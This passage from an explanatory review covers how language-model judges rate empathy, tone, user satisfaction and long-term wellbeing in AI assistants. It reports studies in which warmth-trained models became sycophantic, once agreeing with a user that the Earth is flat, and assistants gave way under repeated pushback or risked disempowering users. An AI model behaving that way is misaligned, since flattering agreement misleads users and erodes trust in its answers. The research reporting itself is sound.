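| Dismisses the person's emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates the person's emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
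| Communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is easy to understand | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The researchers set the threshold for high agreement at 0.58, the median for the experts. The experts met it on ten questions. Gemini met it on nine of those, narrowly missing on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, and had higher agreement than the crowd on all ten. Across the 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree with the experts where they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), while the crowd barely showed this pattern (0.17).

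Crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's own trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. Crowd workers can do better on other tasks. A follow-up study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), found that participants reliably recognised replies that met the experts' criteria as more expressive of empathy.

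The comparison favours Gemini somewhat. Gemini was scored against the median of three experts, which is more stable than any single expert's ratings. This helps explain how it could score 0.59 on a question where the experts' own figure was 0.29. Gemini also had examples with expert scores, while the crowd workers had little or no training. Raters in communication research normally train together first, but these experts didn't, so their agreement could probably have been higher.

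People wrote all the replies in the study, and an assistant's replies may be harder to tell apart. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters scored the replies of three language models 4.14 to 4.20 on average for empathy, and those of people with a background in psychology 3.71, even though the models' replies tended to follow a template. If every assistant validates the user's feelings in much the same words, checking for validation won't show which one understood the user's situation.

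### Where experts disagree

Low agreement between experts can mean that a question is unclear. Experts agreed on whether a reply explored someone's experiences because they could look for questions in the text. To decide whether a reply showed that the supporter understood those experiences, they had to guess what the supporter had grasped and how the reply would come across. Agreement was lower on both questions about showing understanding, in EPITOME and Lend an Ear, than on the questions about advice. This is a problem for a developer who mainly wants to know whether an assistant understood its user.

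Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues recommend refining such questions before using them. Until then, a high kappa with the experts' median shows only that the judge's ratings are close to the middle of three opinions. A developer could replace "Did the assistant show understanding?" with "Did it restate the problem correctly?" The judge would then have something definite to check, but the question would cover less of what the developer wanted to know.

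Gemini's worst result was on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions. The experts reached a kappa of 0.49 on this question and Gemini only 0.17. Dismissive replies may have been rare, but that would not explain the gap, because it would also lower the experts' kappa on the same 50 conversations. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarises the study as showing that models judge empathy almost as well as experts. That is fair for the typical question but not for this one, and the operator of a support service would particularly want to catch dismissive replies.

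The people who had described their situations for Perceived Empathy also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, their ratings matched the crowd's better than the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Experts agreed fairly well with each other about how a reply would make someone feel, but their ratings were only weakly related to how the recipients said they felt. The researchers suspect that recipients and crowd workers matched better partly because both groups rated generously. Even so, agreement with experts shows that a judge can spot supportive behaviour, but not that it can tell whether the recipient felt supported.

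### Scoring tone separately

A judge that picks the better of two replies has to weigh tone against everything else. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated what judges notice from how much they care about it. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of replies and asked which reply was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and empathy. They then fitted this model to each judge's choices:

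$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The list **d**ⱼ records which reply the judge thought had more of each quality, and the weights **w**ⱼ measure how strongly each quality predicts the judge's overall choice. The constant *b*ⱼ accounts for any general lean towards A or B, and *σ* turns the total into a probability.

When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which reply had more of a given quality. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. The 85.9% figure excludes two judges with severe order bias and any comparison where either judge changed its answer when the order of the replies changed, so it leaves out many doubtful cases. Agreement varied by quality and was only 64.2% for factual accuracy.

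The weights differed much more from judge to judge. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The weights describe patterns in a judge's choices, not its inner workings, but they suggest that asking a judge "Which reply is warmer?" is safer than asking "Which reply is better?" The developer can then decide how much warmth should count.

Judges also agree reasonably well with people on simple comparisons of empathy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o matched their choice 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. Both models were better at detecting large differences than subtle ones. A judge that must always name a winner will report some differences that don't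 exist. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports that allowing the answer "both responses are equally empathetic" brought judges' ratings of healthcare messages closer to people's.

Ratings of different aspects of tone can overlap heavily. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' study, the experts' other ratings accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their ratings on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. The ratings for "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" measured almost the same thing.

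The same words can also convey both tone and content. Most of the warmth in the user's draft came from the thanks and the offer of a colleague's name. A judge told to rate the tone and ignore the content would have to decide whether to count these details as tone or content.

### Training models to be warm

Separate scores matter because a change that makes an assistant sound kinder can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) demonstrated this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* with five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. They told GPT-4o to make the replies sound like messages from a closest friend and to leave every fact unchanged. These instructions appear in an earlier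 version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

Training the models to be warmer made wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more likely on average, across questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on general knowledge, at 4.9. When the user's message expressed sadness, the average gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points.

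Warm models were also more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong. When a user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, while the warm model sympathised and told him he was right.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points for Llama-8b on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models in the same way on cold, direct replies. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, which suggests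 that the warm style caused the additional errors.

Shi and colleagues dispute this. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on similar conversations with the original replies unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the misconceptions test fell from 0.74 to 0.65, the same drop as with warm replies. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score fell by 0.26 with the original replies and by 0.11 with warm ones. They conclude that the main problem was training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

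Shi and colleagues included a useful control that Ibrahim and colleagues didn't, but it doesn't explain why larger models held up after cold training and not after warm training. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more opportunity to lose old skills. Some of their tests were multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models write out their answers, as an assistant normally does. On the general-knowledge test, which stayed open-ended, training on warm replies did more harm than training on the original ones in two of the three models. The conversations themselves probably explain much of the damage in small models, and warmth probably adds to it in some settings.

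Shi and colleagues' results also show that a developer who measured only empathy would miss losses in accuracy. With GPT-4o as the judge, warm training raised Llama's score on a test of mental-health advice from 3.47 to 4.28, but its accuracy on misconceptions fell by 9 points. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same test rose from 3.55 to 4.49, while its maths score fell from 0.82 to 0.59.

A warmer tone isn't always better. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its general-knowledge score fell from 0.73 to 0.62. It scored highest when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. Adding emotional remarks to medical questions made the untrained Llama model less accurate, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. A judge that checks only for concern might approve of such a reply.

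### Manner over substance

If warm answers are sometimes less accurate, it matters whether judges reward them anyway. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) uses the term "sentiment bias" for a judge mistaking polite or emotional wording for quality. The best recent figures are for formatting rather than tone. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges chose between two answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was closer to neutral. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average.

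*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) also found that writing style swayed judges of scientific ideas when the ideas stayed the same. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that invented references swayed both model judges and people, so an authoritative manner can influence judgments even when nothing supports it.

None of these experiments compares a warm wrong answer with a plain correct one, so they don't show how often a judge would choose the wrong answer for its warmth alone. Gemma-3-27B's weights suggest that some judges could. The risk is lower when the judge is given the correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark their models' answers and checked its marks against human labels, and it still recorded more errors for the warm models. Advice about a difficult manager has no answer key, so it is harder to tell when a confident,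 kind reply is wrong.

Judges are sometimes right to care about manner. The user with the email, for example, asked for a change of tone. *Judging the Judges* could treat the judges' preference for formatting as a bias because the content was identical and people cared much less about formatting than the judges did. In an email to a manager, headings and bullet points would be a mistake.

### Other languages and indirect speech

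Evidence from English conversations may not apply to languages with different rules about politeness. A Japanese speaker has to choose a level of politeness in the grammar of nearly every sentence, and a friendly form that suits a colleague may offend a customer. A judge could identify the form correctly and still be wrong about whether it suits the relationship.

*EmplifAI* (2026) tested a Gemini model as a judge of empathy in Japanese medical dialogues about situations such as coping with a chronic illness. The judge's ratings largely agreed with people's for replies from smaller models, but agreed less for replies from a GPT model. A developer who tested a judge only on weak assistants might therefore not notice the problem until she used it on a strong one. The paper calls for further validation against human raters, especially on subjective qualities such as empathy.

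Judges may agree less with people when users speak indirectly, as the sycophancy study described earlier suggested. For example, a user who writes "Great, that's really helpful" may be sincere or sarcastic, and a cheerful reply suits only a sincere user. A developer could test whether a judge detects sarcasm by placing that sentence after a useful answer and after one that ignored the question, having the assistant reply "You're welcome!" both times, and checking whether the judge approves of both replies.

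## The user's own satisfaction

A user's satisfaction, the success of the task and a third party's approval are separate, and any one of them can occur without the other two. Suppose the man with the email likes the assistant's three sentences and sends them. He is satisfied, in the sense that he thinks he got what he wanted. If his manager takes offence, the reply has still failed at its task, and an expert who had seen her message could have warned him. A different email might get him out of the project and keep her goodwill, even though he finds it stiff and an annotator marks it down as too long. An annotator who has never seen the manager's message might also approve of an email that the man dislikes and that would offend her.

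Studies that report user satisfaction sometimes measure something else. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), "human satisfaction" is a score from 1 to 5 that a DeepSeek model gave to each reply. Reviewers checked the scores, partly by looking for thanks or complaints in the user's next message, and agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. The score is still a third party's opinion, because it did not come from the programmers. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses a judge that is instructed to consider whether the assistant solved the problem when deciding whether the user was satisfied, so its measure of satisfaction partly reflects success.

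### Satisfactory conversations that failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with task success. A language model played customers of a shop and an airline, and various assistants tried to help them. A largely automatic check established whether each assistant had completed the task, for example by making the right change in the company's database. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7. Of the conversations they rated 5 or higher, 57.5% had failed. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a high rating was no evidence that the assistant had completed the task. One conversation that broke off mid-task got 4.6, the highest rating for any of the deliberately weakened assistants.

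Ratings from two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated closely with the panel's (0.85 and 0.83). A developer who validated the judges against the panel would have concluded that they worked, even though they predicted only the panel's impressions and not how the tasks turned out.

These ratings aren't users' own either, because the raters only read the conversations and the customers were simulated. A real passenger would eventually discover that the airline hadn't changed her flight, and would probably then be less satisfied. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer. That figure is harder to interpret on its own, because it doesn't show whether conversations with lower ratings failed more often.

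Judges did better when they had evidence of the outcome. On a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed, one judge read only the dialogue and rated how it would have felt to the customer. Of the conversations it rated satisfactory, 32.7% had failed. Another judge also saw the customer's goal and the assistant's actions in the company's software, and 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed. The second judge's instructions also told it to prioritize the company's policy and the customer's task, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence and how much from the different instructions.

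### What 21 researchers disliked

A developer can ask users whether they are satisfied. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), after their system had scored well with judges. The system, MyScholarQA, writes reports on the scientific literature. It reads papers that a researcher has chosen and writes a profile of his interests. When he asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a method he uses, and carries out the suggestions he accepts.

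For the first evaluation, the team made synthetic users by grouping computer-science papers by first author and pairing them with research questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, rated 97.1% of the statements in the best model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. Given a profile, it chose the tailored suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. The finished reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures.

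A pilot study had hinted that users might disagree with the judge. Its five participants liked the tailored and generic suggestions about equally often, at around 60%. The judge had been checking whether suggestions matched a researcher's profile, but a suggestion can do that without being one the researcher wants.

The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, corrected their profiles, chose among the suggestions and rated how well the reports carried them out, explaining their reasons aloud. They made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied in 73% of them. One researcher sorted the complaints by type, and a second checked 60 of the labels and agreed with 90% of them. The nine most common faults are listed below. Each percentage is the fault's share of complaints about that part of the system.

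| Part | Fault | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| | Applies something true of a few papers to the user in general | 17.9% |
| | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Suggestions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
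| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| | Ignores part of an accepted suggestion | 22.8% |

According to Balepur and colleagues, the earlier metrics missed all nine faults. This is convincing for most of them, because a profile can describe a paper accurately and still be wrong about the person who chose it. But the metrics did partly cover two of the faults. One metric checked whether suggestions contradicted the question, and another checked whether reports followed the suggestions. MyScholarQA scored 83.2% on the second, which was lenient: a report passed if it followed the suggestion at any point, while participants also noticed requirements that the report had dropped.

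Some of the rarer complaints would be very hard for an outside reader to anticipate. In 8.3% of the complaints about profiles, the statement was true but the user didn't care about it. In 13.5% of the complaints about suggestions, the user didn't trust the system to carry out the suggestion.

### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

To address the possible objection that the judge was answering the wrong questions, Balepur and colleagues asked four language models directly whether a user would be satisfied, for each of the nine faults. The models had the same material as the user, along with a definition of the fault and six worked examples.

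For every output that a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked. One was chosen at random, and the other, the "hard" negative, was the liked output closest in style to the disliked one. The hard negative stops a judge from succeeding by noticing a difference in style. Adding a second liked output also raises the accuracy a judge has to beat from one-half to two-thirds, because a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time.

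None of the four models did significantly better than that program on any fault. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't mean that the models knew nothing about what users wanted. Let *d* be the share of disliked outputs that a judge catches and *a* the share of liked outputs that it accepts. Its accuracy in this test is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{d + 2a}{3}$$

A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and accepted 70% of the liked ones would score (0.6 + 1.4)/3, or 66.7%. The program that always answers "satisfied" gets the same score without catching any of the disliked outputs. A developer choosing outputs for human review would much prefer the judge.

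The test was also small. The published percentages imply that the rarest of the nine faults had about 18 disliked outputs, and so about 54 test items. With that few, a judge would need to be right about 80% of the time to beat the two-thirds baseline at the usual 5% significance level. The actual threshold was higher because the researchers corrected for running many tests. The experiment is good evidence that these judges couldn't replace the participants, but weak evidence about whether they could help find complaints.

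Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system and that another prompt or model might do better. Giving the models fewer examples or removing the definitions of the faults made little difference. The judges were general-purpose models, and the researchers suggest training a judge on a larger set of real users' ratings might work.

### Judges that learn from users' feedback

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that knows how a particular user has rated assistants before. It used Chinese conversations in which 90 people had planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study and scored each reply from 1 to 5. A language model wrote a memory of what each user expects, based on the user's ratings on kinds of task other than the one being judged. For example, it compared replies that the user had scored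 3 with replies scored 4 to work out what made a reply good enough. The judge used this memory to score new replies, and a final step adjusted its scores to the user's usual spread of high and low ratings.

| Method | Correlation with the user's scores | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained on ratings | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Judges without the user's history | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
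| Score reused from the user's own history | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The memory roughly doubled the correlation, but reusing one of the user's past scores did nearly as well. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing how generously or harshly someone rates, rather than from understanding the reply better. The judge with the memory had a clearer advantage in finding replies that left users dissatisfied, which is the more useful task for a developer. Even so, its F1 was 0.37, so it missed many of them, raised many false alarms, or both. It also needed earlier ratings, and the users scored about 72 replies each on average, far more than most people would rate voluntarily.

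The poor results for the two trained models are weak evidence of what training could achieve, because both were versions of BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model than those now used as judges.

Feedback from users can also help a developer choose a judging prompt. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes how a team at Microsoft Bing tried several prompts and kept one whose verdicts agreed with feedback from the people who had made the searches. Judges set up this way could do substantially better than human judges who hadn't made the searches. This is the strongest result here for judges that learn from users, but deciding whether a web page is relevant to a search is a narrower task than deciding whether an email suits its sender.

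The most direct feedback is a complaint in the conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. Two models, one large and one small, revised each reply twice, once with the objection and once without it. According to a judge that could read the objection, the large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

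The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the user's original request and the two revisions, but not the objection. In 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's, it preferred the revision that had fixed the problem. Some of the remaining cases were ties rather than preferences for the worse revision.

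There is some doubt about which revisions fixed the users' problems. When a person checked a sample of those decisions, agreement with the judge was low (kappa 0.24). A second experiment avoids most of this doubt because the researchers planted the errors themselves. In one example, they changed a command to delete inactive users from a database into a command to delete all users. Human agreement on whether a revision had fixed the error was much higher in this experiment, at 0.81. The judge preferred the corrected version 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

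A judge could in principle have found many of the planted errors without help from a user, so these failures are partly ordinary mistakes. Complaints about personal needs should be harder still. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded these from the real conversations because they wanted improvements that would help everyone who asked the same question. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. After the filtering, 47.9% of the complaints remained.

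A developer who grades old conversations should also give the judge the user's next message, since it may contain a complaint. However, *ThoughtTrace* showed that such messages can be misleading.

### Simulated users

Feedback from real users is slow to collect, so developers often have a language model play the user. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven such simulators with real people. They took about 1,000 conversations in 16 areas, including health, travel and job applications, and summarised what each user was trying to do. They then told the simulators to pursue the same tasks with a chatbot and compared the resulting conversations with the originals.

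One measure was how often users gave different kinds of feedback, such as praise, a complaint or a request to try again. If *p*ᵢ is the share of real messages with feedback of type *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of simulated ones, the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The measure is 0% when the shares match exactly and 100% when they don't overlap at all. The researchers also applied it to the personal information that users revealed. The table shows five of the simulators.

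| Who played the user | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3, told to act as "a human user" | 309 | 27.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, same instruction | 418 | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2, same instruction | 659 | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with a detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3% | 91.5% |

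The simulated users tended to write more than real users, praise the chatbot more and volunteer more about their relationships, past and plans. A detailed persona made GPT-5.2 less realistic in this respect. Its simulated users wrote about 300 words per message, compared with about 21 for real users. A simulated version of the man with the email might well explain the manager's whole message in his first request, and the assistant would then pass without having to work out what the real man left unsaid.

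Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that such tests could make chatbots look better than they are, though they did not measure how much scores would rise. UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, came closest to real behaviour, but it had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations. It also left out some things that real people included, such as mentions of clients and colleagues when applying for jobs. The real conversations may also no longer reflect how people use chatbots.

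Simulated users can still help developers rank assistants on tasks with a checkable outcome. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 versions of assistants, and the ranking by a judge that saw the goal and the assistant's actions correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. Replacing the model that played the customers barely changed the correlation. The judge was much less dependable when two assistants were close in quality, which is the comparison developers face when choosing between two good versions. It picked the less successful assistant in 31% of these close pairs.

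None of this measures the user's own satisfaction. A simulated user has no real email to send to a manager, so its reported satisfaction with a reply is one more third-party opinion.

### Scoring by the user's goal

If a user's goal is visible in the conversation, a developer can score whether the assistant achieved it instead of whether the user was satisfied. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for AIDA, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions and does small jobs such as booking meeting rooms. Typical requests, such as "Where can I submit expenses?" or an application for sick leave, leave little doubt about what the employee wants.

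The method first divides a conversation into goals. An employee might ask about a policy, then about a project, then for a translation, which makes three. Language models then decide whether each reply succeeded, and a goal counts as achieved only if every reply to it did. Write *q*ⱼ = 1 for a successful reply and 0 for a failure. For *K* goals, the goal success rate is

$$\text{GSR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\prod_{j \in G_k} q_j$$

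where *G*ₖ is the set of replies to goal *k*. A single failure makes the product zero. An employee who gets the right answer after rephrasing her question may leave satisfied, but her goal still counts as a failure because the first reply let her down.

AIDA achieved 77.7% of 1,915 sampled goals, but only 66% of those that took more than one exchange. Piskala and colleagues attribute the drop to the complexity of longer conversations, but some of it follows from the formula, which counts a goal as achieved only if every reply succeeds. If each reply had an independent 90% chance of success, the assistant would achieve 90% of the goals that took one reply and 73% of those that took three.

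Three language models made each decision by majority vote, following written standards from experts in the business, and people settled the cases in which all three disagreed. When human experts applied the same standards, they agreed with the models about 75% of the time. Agreement required a match on where each goal began, which replies succeeded and why any failure happened. The experts and the models differed on the first two in only 13% of conversations. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and the experts were not the employees who asked the questions.

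Even so, the scores probably reveal failures that employees' feedback would miss. Employees gave explicit negative feedback in 0.9% of conversations with one exchange and 2.65% of longer ones, while more than a fifth of goals failed. The feedback rates count conversations rather than goals, so they aren't directly comparable with the failure rate, but a developer who relied on complaints would miss most of the failures.

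Piskala and colleagues say their method suits tasks with clear criteria for success, and they give email writing as an example of a task where quality depends heavily on the user.

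## Long-term goals and wellbeing

A long-term goal is one that a user can be seen to have met only after the conversation. The man with the email, for example, hopes to learn over the year to write such emails alone, and this week's transcript can't show whether he will. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for assistants that serve users' wellbeing, gives examples of what such goals involve: less regret, steady progress, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These may take days, weeks or longer to appear.

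If someone tells a judge about the goal, it can check whether a reply takes account of it. A reply that shortens the email and explains why the second apology weakens it does so, while a reply that only returns the new text does not. But the judge can't observe whether the man writes his next refusal without help. To estimate whether a reply will leave him better off, it has to make two forecasts:

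$$\Pr(\text{better off} \mid t, r, g) = \sum_{a} \Pr(a \mid t, r, g)\;\Pr(\text{better off} \mid a, t, g)$$

Here *t* is the transcript before the reply, *r* is the reply, *g* is the user's goal, and *a* is what he does afterwards. He might study the explanation, or paste in the text and forget the rest. The judge has to estimate how likely each action is and how well it would serve his goal, and both estimates remain uncertain even when the goal is written down. Unlike doubt about an unstated purpose, the user can't clear this up by explaining himself, because he doesn't yet know how things will turn out either.

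### Ten rounds of pushback

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built a test called GoalPref-Bench from 250 conflicts between a long-term goal and an immediate preference. In one, a person who needs to keep to a budget wants reasons to buy something now. GPT-4o expanded each conflict into a detailed scenario that describes the situation, the person's goal, the conflicting preference, and the assistant's job, which always matches the goal. Each scenario also includes reasons for serving the goal, reasons for giving in to the preference, and facts the person doesn't know, such as costs and deadlines.

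One model, Qwen3 235B, then played both the assistant and the user for ten rounds. As the user, it was instructed to reject advice that took effort, play down difficulties and ask for shortcuts. As the assistant, it received the facts and both sets of reasons. After each round, GPT-4o mini judged whether the assistant was still serving the goal or had given in to the preference.

The researchers ran three versions. In the generic version, the assistant knew nothing personal about the user. In the second, it received a persona, a short description of an invented person with details such as age, education and personality. In the third, the user also argued from that persona's experiences and relationships.

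The assistant gave way more often as the rounds went on, with the odds rising by a factor of about 1.4 per round in the researchers' statistical model. The persona alone made no detectable difference, but when the user argued from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times those in the generic version. If the assistant gave way in 5% of generic replies, for example, that ratio would raise the share to about 20%. The ratio is not fixed at 4.6, because the model allowed the gap between versions to change from round to round.

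GPT-4o wrote the goal into each scenario, and the judge's prompt stated the goal, the preference and the conflict between them, so the judge never had to infer what the user wanted in the long run. The prompt left out the facts about costs and deadlines, so the judge also had little basis for assessing whether the advice would work. It could only compare later replies with the assistant's first one to check whether the assistant kept recommending what the goal seemed to require.

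The scoring also doesn't allow for a user changing her mind. A real person who argues ten times that she would rather have the coat than the savings may mean it. A personal argument can also be a good reason to change the plan, as when someone in a training program says that an old knee injury rules out running. The judge is told to count an easier alternative as giving way if it undermines the goal, but whether it does is hard to decide. Some of the increase in the third version may reflect sensible adjustments. Kelley and Riedl cite earlier research to support using language-model judges but don't report checking these labels against human ones.

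The instructions do usefully distinguish one thing, softening the tone, from giving in to the user. In another part of the study, nine models answered 250 personal-advice questions with and without a persona. The judge found the replies written with a persona more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. Kinder replies often challenged the user more, so developers can't treat warmth as a sign that an assistant has given in.

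### The question put to the rater

People can also weigh a long-term goal if asked. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Oracles* with replies to personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They call a reply "oracular" if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script instead of information that would help the user reach their own. A judge can detect this from the text fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels agreed with two human annotators' labels at kappas of 0.64 and 0.66, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.72.

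The researchers retrained four small open models to be less oracular. They took 6,821 requests that had received oracular replies, had Gemini write a less oracular reply to each, and trained the models to prefer the new replies to the old ones. Then 198 people recruited through Prolific each compared ten pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. One group chose the reply they preferred, and the other chose the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation.

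| Basis for the choice | Chose the retrained model's reply | p-value against an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 46% | 0.006 |
| Wanting to reason for oneself | 53% | 0.048 |

Raters favored a different model when they were asked a different question. If a developer asks raters only which reply they prefer, the winning model may not be the one they would choose for learning or independence. The same caution applies to a language-model judge, because its prompt contains the question it answers.

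The effect is small, however, at seven choices in a hundred, and raters thinking of self-discovery still chose the original models 47% of the time. The p-values are also consistent with a test that treats the roughly 990 choices per group as independent, although each person made ten. If each person's choices tended to be alike, accounting for that would raise the p-value of 0.048 above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference between the groups is better supported than the claim that a majority of the second group favoured the retrained models.

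The raters were also reading other people's requests, taken from existing collections, so they were not themselves facing decisions such as whether to leave a job. Nobody measured whether the replies they chose helped anyone to think. The second group predicted which reply would serve a goal the researchers had given them, much as a judge does when its prompt states the goal. An automatic scoring model showed a similar preference to the first group, giving its lowest quality ratings to the models that had become least oracular. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which seem less helpful at the time.

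The researchers also tried changing the assistants' prompts. Telling an assistant that the user wanted to figure the matter out himself made its replies less oracular. Asking it to infer the user's three most plausible long-term goals before replying had no significant effect. In another test, the assistant had to guess whether the user wanted self-discovery, learning or a fast answer. Three commercial models chose the fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, while four small open models chose it at most 8% of the time. A judge that isn't told the user's goal would have to make a similar guess, and these results suggest the guess could depend heavily on which model is judging.

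### Approval and possible harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often an assistant might disempower people who use it for their own affairs. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. By their definition, an assistant disempowers a user when it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

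A transcript rarely reveals a user's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An assistant might confirm a user's delusion, make moral judgments for them, or take over their personal decisions. In one group of conversations, assistants wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying. Users seemed to send the messages with little or no change.

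Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the grade was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
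|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs were in fact distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

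The rates are low overall but much higher in conversations where people ask for advice about their lives. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because they depend on users returning to the conversation and mentioning it. Some users did return after sending a message the assistant had drafted and wrote that "it wasn't me", but anyone who regretted a message and simply closed the window would not have been counted.

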